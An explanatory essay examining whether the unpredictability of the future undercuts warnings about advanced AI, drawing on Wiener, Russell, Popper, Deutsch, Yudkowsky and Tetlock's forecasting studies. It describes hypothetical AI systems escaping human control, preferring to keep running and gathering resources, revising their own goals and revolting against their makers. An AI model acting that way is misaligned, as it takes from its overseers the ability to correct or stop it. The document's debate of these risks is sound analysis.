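# The objection that nobody can predict the dangers of advanced AI, and how it compares with claims of certainty

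## What warnings about advanced AI claim, and what the objection says

Since the middle of the twentieth century, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have warned that machines far more capable than people could slip out of human control and do enormous harm. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the idea back to the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines might come to rule the world, and to Alan Turing, who told the public in 1951 to expect intelligent machines to take control eventually. Academics mostly left the subject to filmmakers until the 2010s. By May 2023 it was respectable enough that leaders of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

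People who hear warnings about advanced AI often respond that nobody can predict the future. This response is natural, but it is hard to say exactly what follows from it.

Most of the warnings concern superintelligence, an AI system that is much better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. A program that beats every chess grandmaster does not count, because chess is only one task. Nobody has announced a superintelligent system. Definitions vary slightly. The essay *ASI existential risk*, for instance, also requires that the system be able to act in the physical world.

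The feared outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Vold and Harris use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of disasters by scope (how many people, over how many generations) and severity, and an existential catastrophe ranks at the extreme of both. An asteroid like the one that killed off the dinosaurs would qualify, but a large pandemic normally would not, because the survivors recover and the loss is not permanent.

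### Why a machine might be dangerous

The usual worry about advanced AI is that a machine will pursue the purpose people put into it, and people are bad at writing their purposes down. This has little to do with malice or with machines becoming conscious. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave an early version in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In a grimmer example, a machine learns from war games when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win by those rules at the cost of the country itself. Speed makes this worse, because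 the people who could intervene may not understand what the machine is doing until it has finished. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine they cannot stop in time "had better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really have.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, later made the point in terms of optimisation, in a passage that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reproduced on its website. He wrote that a system that maximises some quantities will often push quantities left out of its goal to extreme values, and that people may care a great deal about one of those. He added that a capable system, whatever its task, will prefer to keep running and to gather resources because both help it succeed.

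Neither argument includes a date. Wiener passed on his friends' guess that machines would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but declined to make any such prediction himself. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the problem longer than almost anyone, gave a very wide range of dates for human-level AI. It leaned later than the most-cited AI scientists, whose median answer gave a 50% chance by 2050. MIRI still wanted safety work to start at once because it expected the work to take decades.

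### The objection in its everyday form

In everyday speech, the objection is that the future is unpredictable, so there is no point in considering these scenarios. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, states it as a rule that "we ought to dismiss long-range forecasts with low confidence scores".

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Lanier (2014) applied something like this rule to an imagined example, cheap 3-D-printed drones that hunt people down. He argued that society should deal with the drones and need not worry about an AI flying them, "because that's speculative". He also gave a better reason, that the drones would be just as deadly if teenagers flew them. But the drones were speculative too. Lanier allowed that the problem might never arise and still wanted society to do something about it, so he did not treat being speculative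 as enough reason to dismiss a danger.

The charitable version of the objection starts from the fact that people predict the distant future badly, especially when they predict specific scenarios. The prediction that AI will matter a great deal to the economy is general and hard to get wrong. A well-known thought experiment, in which an AI given the job of making paperclips turns the planet into paperclips, describes a specific scenario, and most specific scenarios about the distant future never come true. Stories of AI catastrophe also tend to be specific, so the objector concludes that they are probably wrong.

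Each scenario for an AI disaster is probably unlikely on its own, but it doesn't follow that some kind of disaster is unlikely. Suppose there are twenty ways for things to go badly, no two of which can both happen, and each has one chance in 200. Someone who bets against any single one of them will nearly always win, but the chance that one of the twenty happens is 20 × 1/200, or one in ten. Similarly, a doctor may have no idea which illness will kill a ninety-year-old patient and still be quite sure that one of them will within thirty years. The total can also be tiny, as it is for twenty scenarios at one in a billion each, so we can't judge how likely a disaster is from our failure to foresee its exact form.

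"Nobody can predict the future" can stand for at least four arguments, and people switch between them without noticing.

- Nobody can predict future knowledge even in principle, because to predict a discovery in detail is already to have made it. The philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch argue along these lines.
- Long-range forecasts have a poor record, so new ones deserve little trust.
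- The probabilities that people attach to AI catastrophe are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, press this complaint.
- Since nobody knows how things will turn out, the sensible course is to carry on building, a view close to that of the economist Tyler Cowen.

Popper and Deutsch address what anyone can know, while Cowen addresses what to do. A person's answer to the first question doesn't determine their answer to the second. For example, someone can accept that the forecasting record is very poor and still think it reckless to continue developing AI.

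### Five kinds of statement

People who talk about AI catastrophe make quite different kinds of claims, some of which involve probabilities, so it also matters which claims the objection is aimed at.

A subjective probability is a number that expresses how confident someone is that a statement is true, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). Anyone can assign one to an event that has never happened, which makes the idea useful for discussing the dangers of advanced AI but also easy to misuse.

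One way to constrain a probability estimate is to pick a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new case is. An insurer estimating how likely a nineteen-year-old is to crash a car looks at other nineteen-year-old drivers. Superintelligence has no such obvious class. Grouping it with new machines that frightened people gives a lower estimate of the danger than grouping it with weaker groups' encounters with stronger ones.

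With that in hand, here are the five kinds of statement.

1. "It is possible." Vold and Harris reconstruct the main argument for the danger, and its conclusion is only that people could build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.
2. "It has probability *p*." An example is a 10% chance of human extinction from AI over a few decades, a figure that Narayanan and Kapoor agree would make the issue a top priority if anyone had good grounds for it.
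3. "It will happen if X." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a statement of this kind in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, in *Are you just pessimistic?*, they expect a future that is likely to be wonderful if humanity avoids wiping itself out.
4. "It will happen." The writer Vernor Vinge, whom *The weakest arguments for and against human level AI* quotes, believed in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. (That is a prediction about the machine. A prediction of the catastrophe would have the same form.)
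5. "It will not happen." The title of an article by the sceptic Michael Shermer, *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not an Existential Threat*, is about as plain as this gets.

"It will happen if X" is a conditional prediction, which leaves open whether X will occur. "It will happen" and "it will not happen" are unconditional predictions, and the unpredictability of the future is a bigger problem for these. For example, Vinge predicted in 1993 that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional prediction about what superintelligence would do if it were built. They could be badly wrong, but not knowing when superintelligence will arrive doesn't show that they are.

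From here on, a "warning" means the claim that a catastrophe is possible and likely enough to deserve investigation. This includes the first kind of statement and a rough, modest version of the second, but not the claim that the catastrophe will happen.

### What it takes to deny a possibility

The claim that something may happen is weak, and so hard to deny. It means only that nothing anyone knows rules the event out. To deny it is to claim that something does rule the event out, which is a much stronger claim about the future. If nobody can predict what AI will do in thirty years, that includes predicting that it will do no great harm.

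The same is true when the claims are stated as probabilities. Suppose a danger deserves investigation when its probability is above some threshold *t*. Someone who warns of the danger believes the probability is above *t*, while someone who claims safety believes it is below *t*, either because the catastrophe will not happen or because its probability is negligible. A critic who insists that nobody can estimate the probability at all cannot consistently say whether it is above or below *t*.

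A critic can consistently decline to judge whether advanced AI is safe, as many careful people do, and can fairly expect whoever issues a warning to give reasons for it. But declining to judge does not refute the claim that harm may happen, nor does it justify ignoring the danger. To justify ignoring it, the critic needs another premise, perhaps that the chance of harm is negligible or that attention to the danger would do more harm than good. Both premises are arguable, and neither follows from unpredictability.

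### Why bare possibility is not enough

Showing that a danger is possible does little to support a warning, because many dangers that aren't worth preparing for are also possible. Omaar (2023) made this comparison in response to the statement of May 2023, in *Preparing for an AI Apocalypse Is As Preposterous As Preparing for an Alien Invasion*. Nobody can prove that an alien invasion will not happen, but governments are right to spend almost nothing on it. If "you cannot rule it out" were the only reason to worry about AI, Omaar would be right.

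In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on nanotechnology, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this sort of reasoning a "mere possibility argument", meaning one that draws a conclusion from only the fact that a choice might have some consequence. He found both sides using it. Opponents wanted to stop nanotechnology because it could lead to disaster, and enthusiasts wanted to continue because it could solve many of humanity's problems. The same problem arises with AI. Superintelligence could kill everyone, and it could also cure a plague that would otherwise have killed everyone, but as long as these are mere possibilities, neither is enough to decide what to do.

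Large stakes cannot break the tie, because weighing them requires a probability, which they do not provide. The usual way to weigh them is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 1,000 lives, with no loss otherwise, has an expected loss of ten lives. (As Hansson (2004) points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, some specialists use "risk" to mean this expected loss, while others mean the bad event, its cause or its probability. Two people can therefore disagree about whether AI "is a risk" without disagreeing about AI.) A one-in-a-billion chance that all eight billion people die has an expected toll of eight deaths, which sounds worth some effort to prevent. But the one-in-a-billion figure is made up, and the same calculation could be done for the aliens.

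People who worry about advanced AI like to quote a remark Russell made in 2014, in the online discussion that followed Lanier's essay. He granted that nobody had proved that AI would end the world, but said no proof was needed, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported the remark in *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

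Russell was surely right that proof isn't needed, since people buy fire insurance without proof that there will be a fire. But "more than infinitesimal" is a very low bar, and taken literally, even a one-in-a-trillion risk clears it. His remark is more than an appeal to mere possibility because he also required a convincing argument. He was fairly strict about this, and according to CSER he conceded that many of the existing arguments were unconvincing. His slides on the Future of Life Institute's website set a better threshold. He wrote there that few AI researchers thought superintelligence imminent, that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict, and that a "non-negligible possibility in the medium term" is worth addressing now. He used unpredictability as a reason to start early, since people who can't predict when a breakthrough will come can't rule out that it will come soon.

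Warnings about advanced AI differ from warnings about an alien invasion in two ways. First, people are trying to build advanced AI, while there is no known effort by aliens to invade. Russell noted that better decision-making by machines has been the main goal of AI research. Second, the warning about AI includes a mechanism, which critics can examine step by step. As Vold and Harris reconstruct it, people could build a system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence and might then be unable to control it. The system's goals could conflict with human values, because its intelligence does not determine its goals. And almost any goal gives a system reason to pursue certain subgoals, some of them bad for people.

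Critics can dispute every step of the argument. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio once speculated that all intelligence may run into a "wall of complexity", which would make a decisive advantage hard to gain. Because the event has no precedent, the case for it has to be theoretical. Vold and Harris decline to give it a probability, but they think people can still distinguish plausible scenarios from science fiction. A critic who wants to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction has to find the step that fails, as Bengio tried to do.

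## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

If nobody could know anything about the dangers of advanced AI, a critic could reject the warnings without finding a faulty step in them. In the preface to his 1957 book *The Poverty of Historicism*, Karl Popper gave an argument that seems to show such knowledge is impossible, though he had Marx in mind rather than AI. By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws, which scholars can discover and use to predict what will happen to humanity.

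### Popper's five steps

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, lays out the argument of the preface as follows.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history of the kind that would match theoretical physics.
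5. So historicism, which set out to supply one, collapses.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper thought this claim convincing in itself. If knowledge grows, people will know some things tomorrow that they do not know today, and nobody can know those things today. A physicist who could write down the next century's physics would already know it, so it would be this century's physics. Popper said he also had a formal proof, but he admitted that it was complicated and that many readers might doubt whether it mattered.

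To show how unpredictable knowledge makes history unpredictable, McDonough uses Thomas Malthus, who calculated that population would outgrow the food supply and that mass starvation would follow. Malthus reasoned from the best science of the day, and had no way of knowing what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births. Marx had the same trouble, and caused some of it. Capitalists could read Marx, find out what was supposed to bring them down, and change their ways. (Anyone who publishes a warning about AI is presumably hoping for similar treatment.)

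Soon after stating the argument, Popper wrote that it does not refute every kind of social prediction. His example was economic theories, which can predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. An economist might predict how much a particular set of tax cuts will raise growth over the next twelve months, barring catastrophes. Popper meant to rule out sweeping historical predictions, such as that feudalism has to give way to capitalism and capitalism to socialism.

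The argument is also less conclusive than it looks. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* compares it to a professor who tells the class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. In the same way, if "future knowledge" means things that people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has it now, but logic can't settle whether there will be much of it. The article still considers it a good bet that discoveries nobody expects will shape the next hundred years. Almost anyone would agree, so for most purposes Popper loses little by giving up the claim to a logical proof.

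A stronger objection comes from an example that Mises Wire mentions in passing. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without understanding how to make a television set. Popper's argument shows that nobody can state the content of a discovery before making it, but it leaves open the possibility of foreseeing that a discovery is coming, or roughly what people will be able to do with it. Similarly, someone can describe what a superintelligence would be able to do without knowing how to build one. The date of its arrival is harder to predict, because it depends on how much researchers still have to find out, and they can't measure that beforehand.

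In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper claims only that nobody can predict the course of history as a whole, and someone who cannot do that can still know a few things about it. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends the argument against some of its critics but concludes that it rests on a weak form of historicism itself. That charge might apply to the premise that knowledge strongly influences history. The premise is a generalisation about history, and anyone who applies it to the next century is making a modest prediction that it will remain true.

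### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The version of the argument that people now use against AI forecasts comes mostly from David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found the theory of quantum computing and has followed Popper since he was a student. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch distinguishes prediction, a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, a claim to know what nobody can know yet. According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, prophecy comes from the inability to imagine future knowledge.

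Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details spoils it. In *Against Bayesianism*, he gave the podcast host Joe Walker an example from Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*. When Verne wrote the novel, around 1870, nobody knew whether the South Pole lay on land or on frozen sea. Verne argued that it lay on land because icebergs come from glaciers, glaciers form on land, and there are far more icebergs near the South Pole than near the North. Without the land, the icebergs would make no sense. Verne did not rely on the kind of extrapolation Deutsch distrusts, such as reasoning that this ocean probably has a continent because others do.

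Deutsch's main example of what nobody could have predicted is energy. In 1900, scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could be a source of power. A forecast made then of how the world would produce its energy later in the century would have left out nuclear energy, even as an unlikely option, and the forecaster could not have included it without making the discovery. Forecasters can't sensibly assign probabilities to the possibilities if they don't know about the most important one, so Deutsch goes further than Popper's preface and rejects probabilities too. In a page of reading notes, Zender quotes Deutsch's claim that no good explanation can predict an outcome, or its probability, when new knowledge will significantly affect it.

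In the less-quoted second half of the example, the forecaster of 1900 learns by magic that nuclear power is coming. The forecaster might then conclude that the world will need much less fossil fuel by mid-century, so carbon dioxide will not build up and there will be no global warming. This would also be wrong, because nobody in 1900 knew that an environmental movement would arise and, in Deutsch's view, stigmatise nuclear energy. Deutsch counts moral and political ideas as knowledge too, and holds that even false theories contain some knowledge.

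Taken strictly, this argument would leave very little that anyone could predict. Even the orbit of Mars depends on nobody learning how to move the planet and then deciding to do it. Deutsch accepts this, but he told Walker that the usual forecast is still reasonable because only an extreme change in the human condition would upset it. He also allows forecasts about the atmosphere, which people are already changing. According to the best available explanations, people will change it more, and he thinks it is rational to act on those explanations. So a forecast is not necessarily prophecy just because new knowledge could alter the outcome, but the forecaster needs an explanation whose rivals have failed under criticism.

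Deutsch applies the same test to probabilities. Astronomers have a good explanation of how the rocks in the asteroid belt move, so they can estimate the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. According to Deutsch, they can't do this for an object from the Oort cloud (a distant shell of icy bodies around the solar system) or elsewhere in the galaxy. He drew this distinction when Walker asked about *The Precipice*, in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Ord claims only that the figure has the right order of magnitude, and it already allows for what people will do to reduce the risks. Walker asked whether anyone should use numbers like this to decide which dangers to address, and Deutsch answered, "Basically, absolutely not." He had not read the whole book, but he thought a lot of it was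 good argument and some of it was prophecy.

Part of this disagreement is about what a probability is. Deutsch thinks of it as a feature of physical things such as a shuffled pack of cards, and regards the idea that it measures someone's confidence as a terrible mistake. A listener to a talk that Deutsch gave in 2011 made the opposite complaint in a post on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*. The listener regards probability as a tool for reasoning from incomplete information, which applies to humanity's future as well as to Russian roulette. If Ord's one in six is a subjective probability, it measures Ord's confidence. Deutsch can't show that it is wrong by pointing out that no physical process generates it, though he can still ask why anyone else should care about it.

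For asteroids, at least, Deutsch wants people to prepare even when they can't calculate the odds of an impact. He told Walker that humanity will be kicking itself if one heads for the Earth and there is no fleet of nuclear-powered spaceships to meet it. He wants people to develop the knowledge for such a fleet now.

### Does it reach warnings about AI?

Some of Deutsch's admirers have recently used the argument against AI forecasts such as *AI 2027*, a scenario that assigns dates to future events. They hold that any attempt to chart the path of a technology in advance is prophecy, however statistical it looks. In their view, forecasters who admit that their dates may be wrong are still prophesying, because they treat the technology's arrival as inevitable.

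This is a good objection to a detailed scenario presented as what will happen, since every stage depends on research nobody has done yet. Deutsch is less strict about dates. He admires *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, whose author answered no and explained why the system could not last. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Deutsch remembers the book as only five years off and counts it as correct because its author had an explanation. Yet new ideas surely affected how and when the Soviet Union fell.

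Most warnings about AI claim less than a dated scenario does. One such warning is that if a system with badly specified goals outperforms people, they will lose control of it. This is a conditional prediction, so Popper's concession covers it, and Deutsch accepts such claims too. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded in late 2023, Deutsch said that the probabilities in people's heads are irrelevant, but that it is reasonable to talk about what will happen if somebody makes a computer that does one thing or another.

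Deutsch had just made a conditional prediction of his own about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can think creatively about anything, as a person can. He regards such a program as a person with rights. If people build one and force it to work for them, the only outcome he can see is a slave revolt. He called this the most plausible way for an AI catastrophe to happen, though he guessed that people would not make that mistake.

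Deutsch imagines engineers in 1900 building a thinking machine to solve the problem of energy and confining it to the kinds of knowledge they expected it to need. They would have had no reason to include the properties of uranium, so the machine would never have found nuclear power. Deutsch infers that a machine good enough to solve hard problems has to be free to think of things its makers did not foresee, and therefore can't be both creative and obedient. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, objected that a machine may need freedom to explore ideas without needing freedom to choose its goals. Deutsch replied that a creative system constantly has to choose between conflicting goals, so it must also be able to revise its values.

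Pinker's objection is serious, because a machine could perhaps be creative about means and still keep the ends people gave it, although this would help little if people had specified the ends badly. In any case, Deutsch concluded from the unpredictability of knowledge that people could not keep a creative machine under control. So someone who rejects all warnings about AI because future knowledge is unpredictable can't claim Deutsch's full support.

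None of this shows that the warning is true, and Popper's concession is narrower than it seems. On McDonough's reading, it covers only short-term forecasts with precise conditions. An economist may be able to predict what a stimulus will do over the next few years, but not over fifty. "Outperforms people" and "badly specified goals" are not precise enough. New knowledge could also upset the forecast, because researchers may learn how to control such a system before anyone builds it.

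The person giving the warning can deal with this by adding another condition, "if nobody has found a way to control it by then." The claim is then less likely to be wrong and less informative. People can still dispute whether anyone will find a method in time, but that depends on the growth of knowledge, which Popper said nobody could predict. His argument counts equally against people who are sure that researchers will fail and people who are sure that they will succeed.

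### Predicting the win without the moves

Some people find even the conditional claim presumptuous, because it seems to require knowing what a much cleverer mind would do. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, answers with the example of a chess game between Garry Kasparov, a former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so he would make the same guess about the next move for either player. But he does expect the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss for Kasparov would count against that expectation.

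He also gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but he is confident that it will reach the airport. He needs to know only that the friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* added the example of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to predict. In all of these cases, something adjusts the steps to bring about a fixed result, so an observer can predict the result without knowing the steps.

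Followers of Popper reply that a game of chess creates little new knowledge. The rules and the goal stay the same, and people can often predict small additions to knowledge in a narrow field. A novelist, for example, can predict finishing a book before working out the whole plot. But these followers say a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would depend on kinds of knowledge that nobody has yet, so nobody can predict its course.

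The reply has some merit. Kasparov also had a long record of beating grandmasters, while no superintelligence has a record of anything. But if such a machine would invent new kinds of knowledge, the people hoping to control it can't foresee what it will invent either. That is a poor reason to feel reassured, because someone about to play an opponent who makes up new rules during the game, and is better at it, has less reason for confidence than Mr. G had.

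The chess example has a weakness unrelated to new knowledge. Yudkowsky can predict that Kasparov will win because he knows what Kasparov wants. Applied to a superintelligence, the example suggests that the machine would probably achieve its goals, but not that people would suffer as a result. That conclusion depends on the warning's separate argument that people will specify the goals badly and that most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and keep running. Critics should challenge that argument, though appealing to unpredictability won't help them much.

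### Deutsch's own forecasts

If nobody can predict future knowledge, nobody can predict that a dangerous discovery is a long way off. Deutsch has not always followed this rule. In the dialogue with Pinker, about a year after ChatGPT's release, he guessed that people would be talking about AI and not AGI "for a very long time yet", because he saw no sign of AGI on the horizon. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch also called AGI inevitable.

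Deutsch has a good explanation of why AGI is possible. A universal computer can carry out any computation that a physical object can, and a brain is a physical object, so some program must exist that does what a brain does. He thinks people lack the knowledge of how to write it. But then the arrival of AGI depends on future knowledge, so by his own account he can't know that AGI is far away or that it is certain to come.

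Deutsch did say "I would guess", and he had earlier distinguished such guesses from prophecies. Walker had pointed to a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* about people becoming immortal within the next few lifetimes, in the sense that ageing would no longer kill them. Deutsch answered that if he had written that humans will solve the problem within a certain number of years, it was a prophecy and he should not have put it that way, but if he was only describing a personal conjecture, it could stand. By this standard his remark about AGI can stand too. But a personal guess about when someone will have an idea is a weak basis for his practical conclusion that the dispute over AGI had no consequences for hiring people to work on safety. He compared an AGI safety researcher to a starship safety researcher, who has nothing sensible to work on because nobody knows what technology starships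 will use.

*The Beginning of Infinity* gives an example of the same mistake. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson judged the chance that new discoveries would ever replace the established laws of physics "exceedingly remote". Within eleven years Max Planck and Albert Einstein had published the first papers on quantum theory and relativity. Michelson saw no sign of these theories in the physics of his day, and Deutsch argues that there could not have been one. Looking for signs of AGI in the computer science of 2023 would probably work no better.

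Deutsch has since argued that nobody can test for general intelligence the way they test software, because a general intelligence is distinguished by its own history of choosing what matters to it. He was responding to a test for AGI that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed, as The Decoder reports in *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. If there is no ordinary test for AGI, its signs are harder to recognise, and failing to see it coming is poor evidence that it isn't coming.

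Some of his admirers have the same difficulty. They reject AI forecasts as prophecy, but they also say that AI will not cause long-term unemployment and that the future will probably be richer and safer. They may be right, but new knowledge will shape that future too, so their forecasts are open to the same objection.

### Is prophecy biased towards pessimism?

Deutsch also claims that prophecy tends towards pessimism, because forecasters imagine future problems using what is known now and so leave out solutions that nobody has invented yet. Malthus is the standard example.

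A poster in *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future* asked, though, how anyone could know which way forecasts lean if the future is unknowable. Another thought it inconsistent to expect the future to be better than one expects. On this view, an estimate that a forecaster knows to be biased is not their best estimate. A forecaster who knows that an estimate is too gloomy should correct it, by giving some probability to a solution that nobody has thought of yet, until it is no longer clear which way the estimate errs.

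Deutsch has part of an answer, because people can know that a method leaves something out without knowing how much. Someone who plans for retirement assuming they will never get another pay rise can know that they will probably end up with more money than they planned for, without knowing the size of any rise. But this example depends on pay going up more often than down. To apply the same reasoning to knowledge, people would have to know that the discoveries a forecast leaves out will do more to solve problems than to cause them.

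The forecaster of 1900 who left out nuclear power also left out nuclear weapons. Deutsch's motto, which Pinker likes to recite, includes the line that solutions create new problems. In the second half of the energy example, the forecaster who learns about nuclear power is too optimistic and expects a world without global warming. Deutsch also told Walker that people who speculated about the future in the nineteenth century were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it.

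Deutsch's argument also depends on the claim that new knowledge protects people more than it endangers them. He believes this, which is why he rejects Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing beads from an urn that may contain a fatal one. The claim may be true of knowledge in general, but with AI the danger is itself something that nobody has invented yet. A forecast that leaves out every undiscovered idea will leave out both superintelligence and the means of controlling it, so the omission alone doesn't show whether the forecast is too pessimistic or too optimistic.

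### Small steps and large ones

Popper thought that nobody could foresee the effects of a large change to society, or work out afterwards which cause had produced which effect. He therefore preferred what he called piecemeal social engineering to pressing ahead and hoping. In this method, people make small changes that they can reverse, see what goes wrong, and correct it, which they can do only if they survive the mistake.

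AI development partly fits this description. Companies release one model after another and can withdraw any that misbehave, so a follower of Popper might reasonably approve of how things have gone so far. But if the warnings are right, one of these steps will eventually produce a system that people can't switch off, and from outside it may look much like the step before. Someone who believes that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable can't claim to know which step it will be. They have more reason than most people to check each step before taking it, because trial and error doesn't work if people can't correct the first mistake.

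Popper's advice is also a reason to doubt some proposed remedies. He argued that rulers who want to remake a whole society have to concentrate power and repress dissent, and then can't find out whether their plan is working. A worldwide ban on some kinds of AI research would be large-scale social engineering, with effects that nobody could fully foresee. Deutsch also thinks that slowing the growth of knowledge is one of the most dangerous things a civilisation can do. But governments could repeal a ban that turned out to be a mistake, provided that nothing else had destroyed them first.

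## What the record of forecasts shows

A critic who finds Popper's logic too clever can make much the same objection without it. People have a long record of forecasting badly, the critic says, so their forecasts about AI deserve little trust. This version depends on how well people forecast, and there is a fair amount of evidence about that.

### Tetlock's experts

Most people who make this complaint have one study in mind. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, spent about two decades collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and comparing them with what happened. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of wars between countries. The experts gave probabilities for a fixed set of answers, such as a country's borders expanding,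 shrinking or staying the same, so Tetlock could compare their accuracy with that of a chimpanzee throwing darts, which would get a question with three answers right a third of the time.

Experts have forecast only slightly better than random guessing. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reports that the average expert did slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same. The University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* reports that the experts with the biggest media profiles tended to forecast less accurately than little-known colleagues.

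Some experts forecast much better than others, which people who quote the chimpanzee usually leave out. One group would have done much worse than the chimpanzee, while another would have beaten it and sometimes the simple rule too. Tetlock called the weaker forecasters hedgehogs, after an essay by Isaiah Berlin, because they saw everything through one big theory. The better ones, the foxes, drew on many ideas. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own field, which should worry anyone with one big theory of how AI will turn out, whether they expect disaster or abundance.

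The study is also a poor guide to forecasts over decades, because nearly all of its questions looked five years ahead or less. Tetlock has since written that the study contained no data on whether longer forecasts are futile.

### Forecasts over twenty-five years

Tetlock had, however, asked a few people for 10- and 25-year forecasts, without expecting much from them. The last of these came due in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores.

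Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change in 40 cases where trouble was plausible. Tetlock and colleagues graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

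Two simple rules served as benchmarks for the forecasters. One always predicts no change. The other gives every case the same probability of change, equal to the share of cases that did change, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Brier score over 25 years | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Rule using the true rate of change | 0.10 | 0.17 |
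| Rule predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The nuclear specialists did well, giving an average chance of 72% to the cases in which a country acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to the rest. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over anyone else, though both groups beat the simple rules.

These results are evidence against the view that nobody can ever forecast decades ahead, but not for much more than that. Only four of the thirteen participants in 1988 were nuclear specialists, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues had picked things that change slowly to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and they admit that the period was calm. AI does not change slowly, and no country has built a superintelligence, so forecasters have no earlier cases from which to learn the warning signs.

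### Forecasts that nobody can score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence of how well past long-range forecasts had turned out. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how far to trust its own forecasts. Ideally, he would have found thousands of old forecasts and a record of which came true, but he mostly found reasons why the old forecasts teach so little.

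Many forecasts are too vague to score. Someone predicted in 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would fulfill this prediction. By contrast, anyone can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

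Even a precise forecast is hard to judge if the forecaster did not state a level of confidence. Being right half the time is a fine result for someone who was 50% sure but a bad one for someone who was 90% sure. The difficulty of the questions also matters, since anyone can build a good record from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. Old forecasting exercises rarely include a simple rule or a poll of ordinary people for comparison. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises went back to check the forecasts.

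He complains that most people argue about long-range forecasting by listing examples that suit them, which is easy to do with AI. In 1960, Wiener's friends expected chess programs to reach master level in 10 to 25 years, and they were right, since a program called Belle earned a master's rating in 1983. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence too early. Neither example helps much in judging the next forecast.

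Nobody knows whether long-range forecasts in general have a poor record, because most of them have no record at all. The lack of a record is still a reason to distrust a new forecast, but it is a different reason from a record of failure, and it doesn't show which way the new forecast is likely to be wrong.

### Dates for human-level AI

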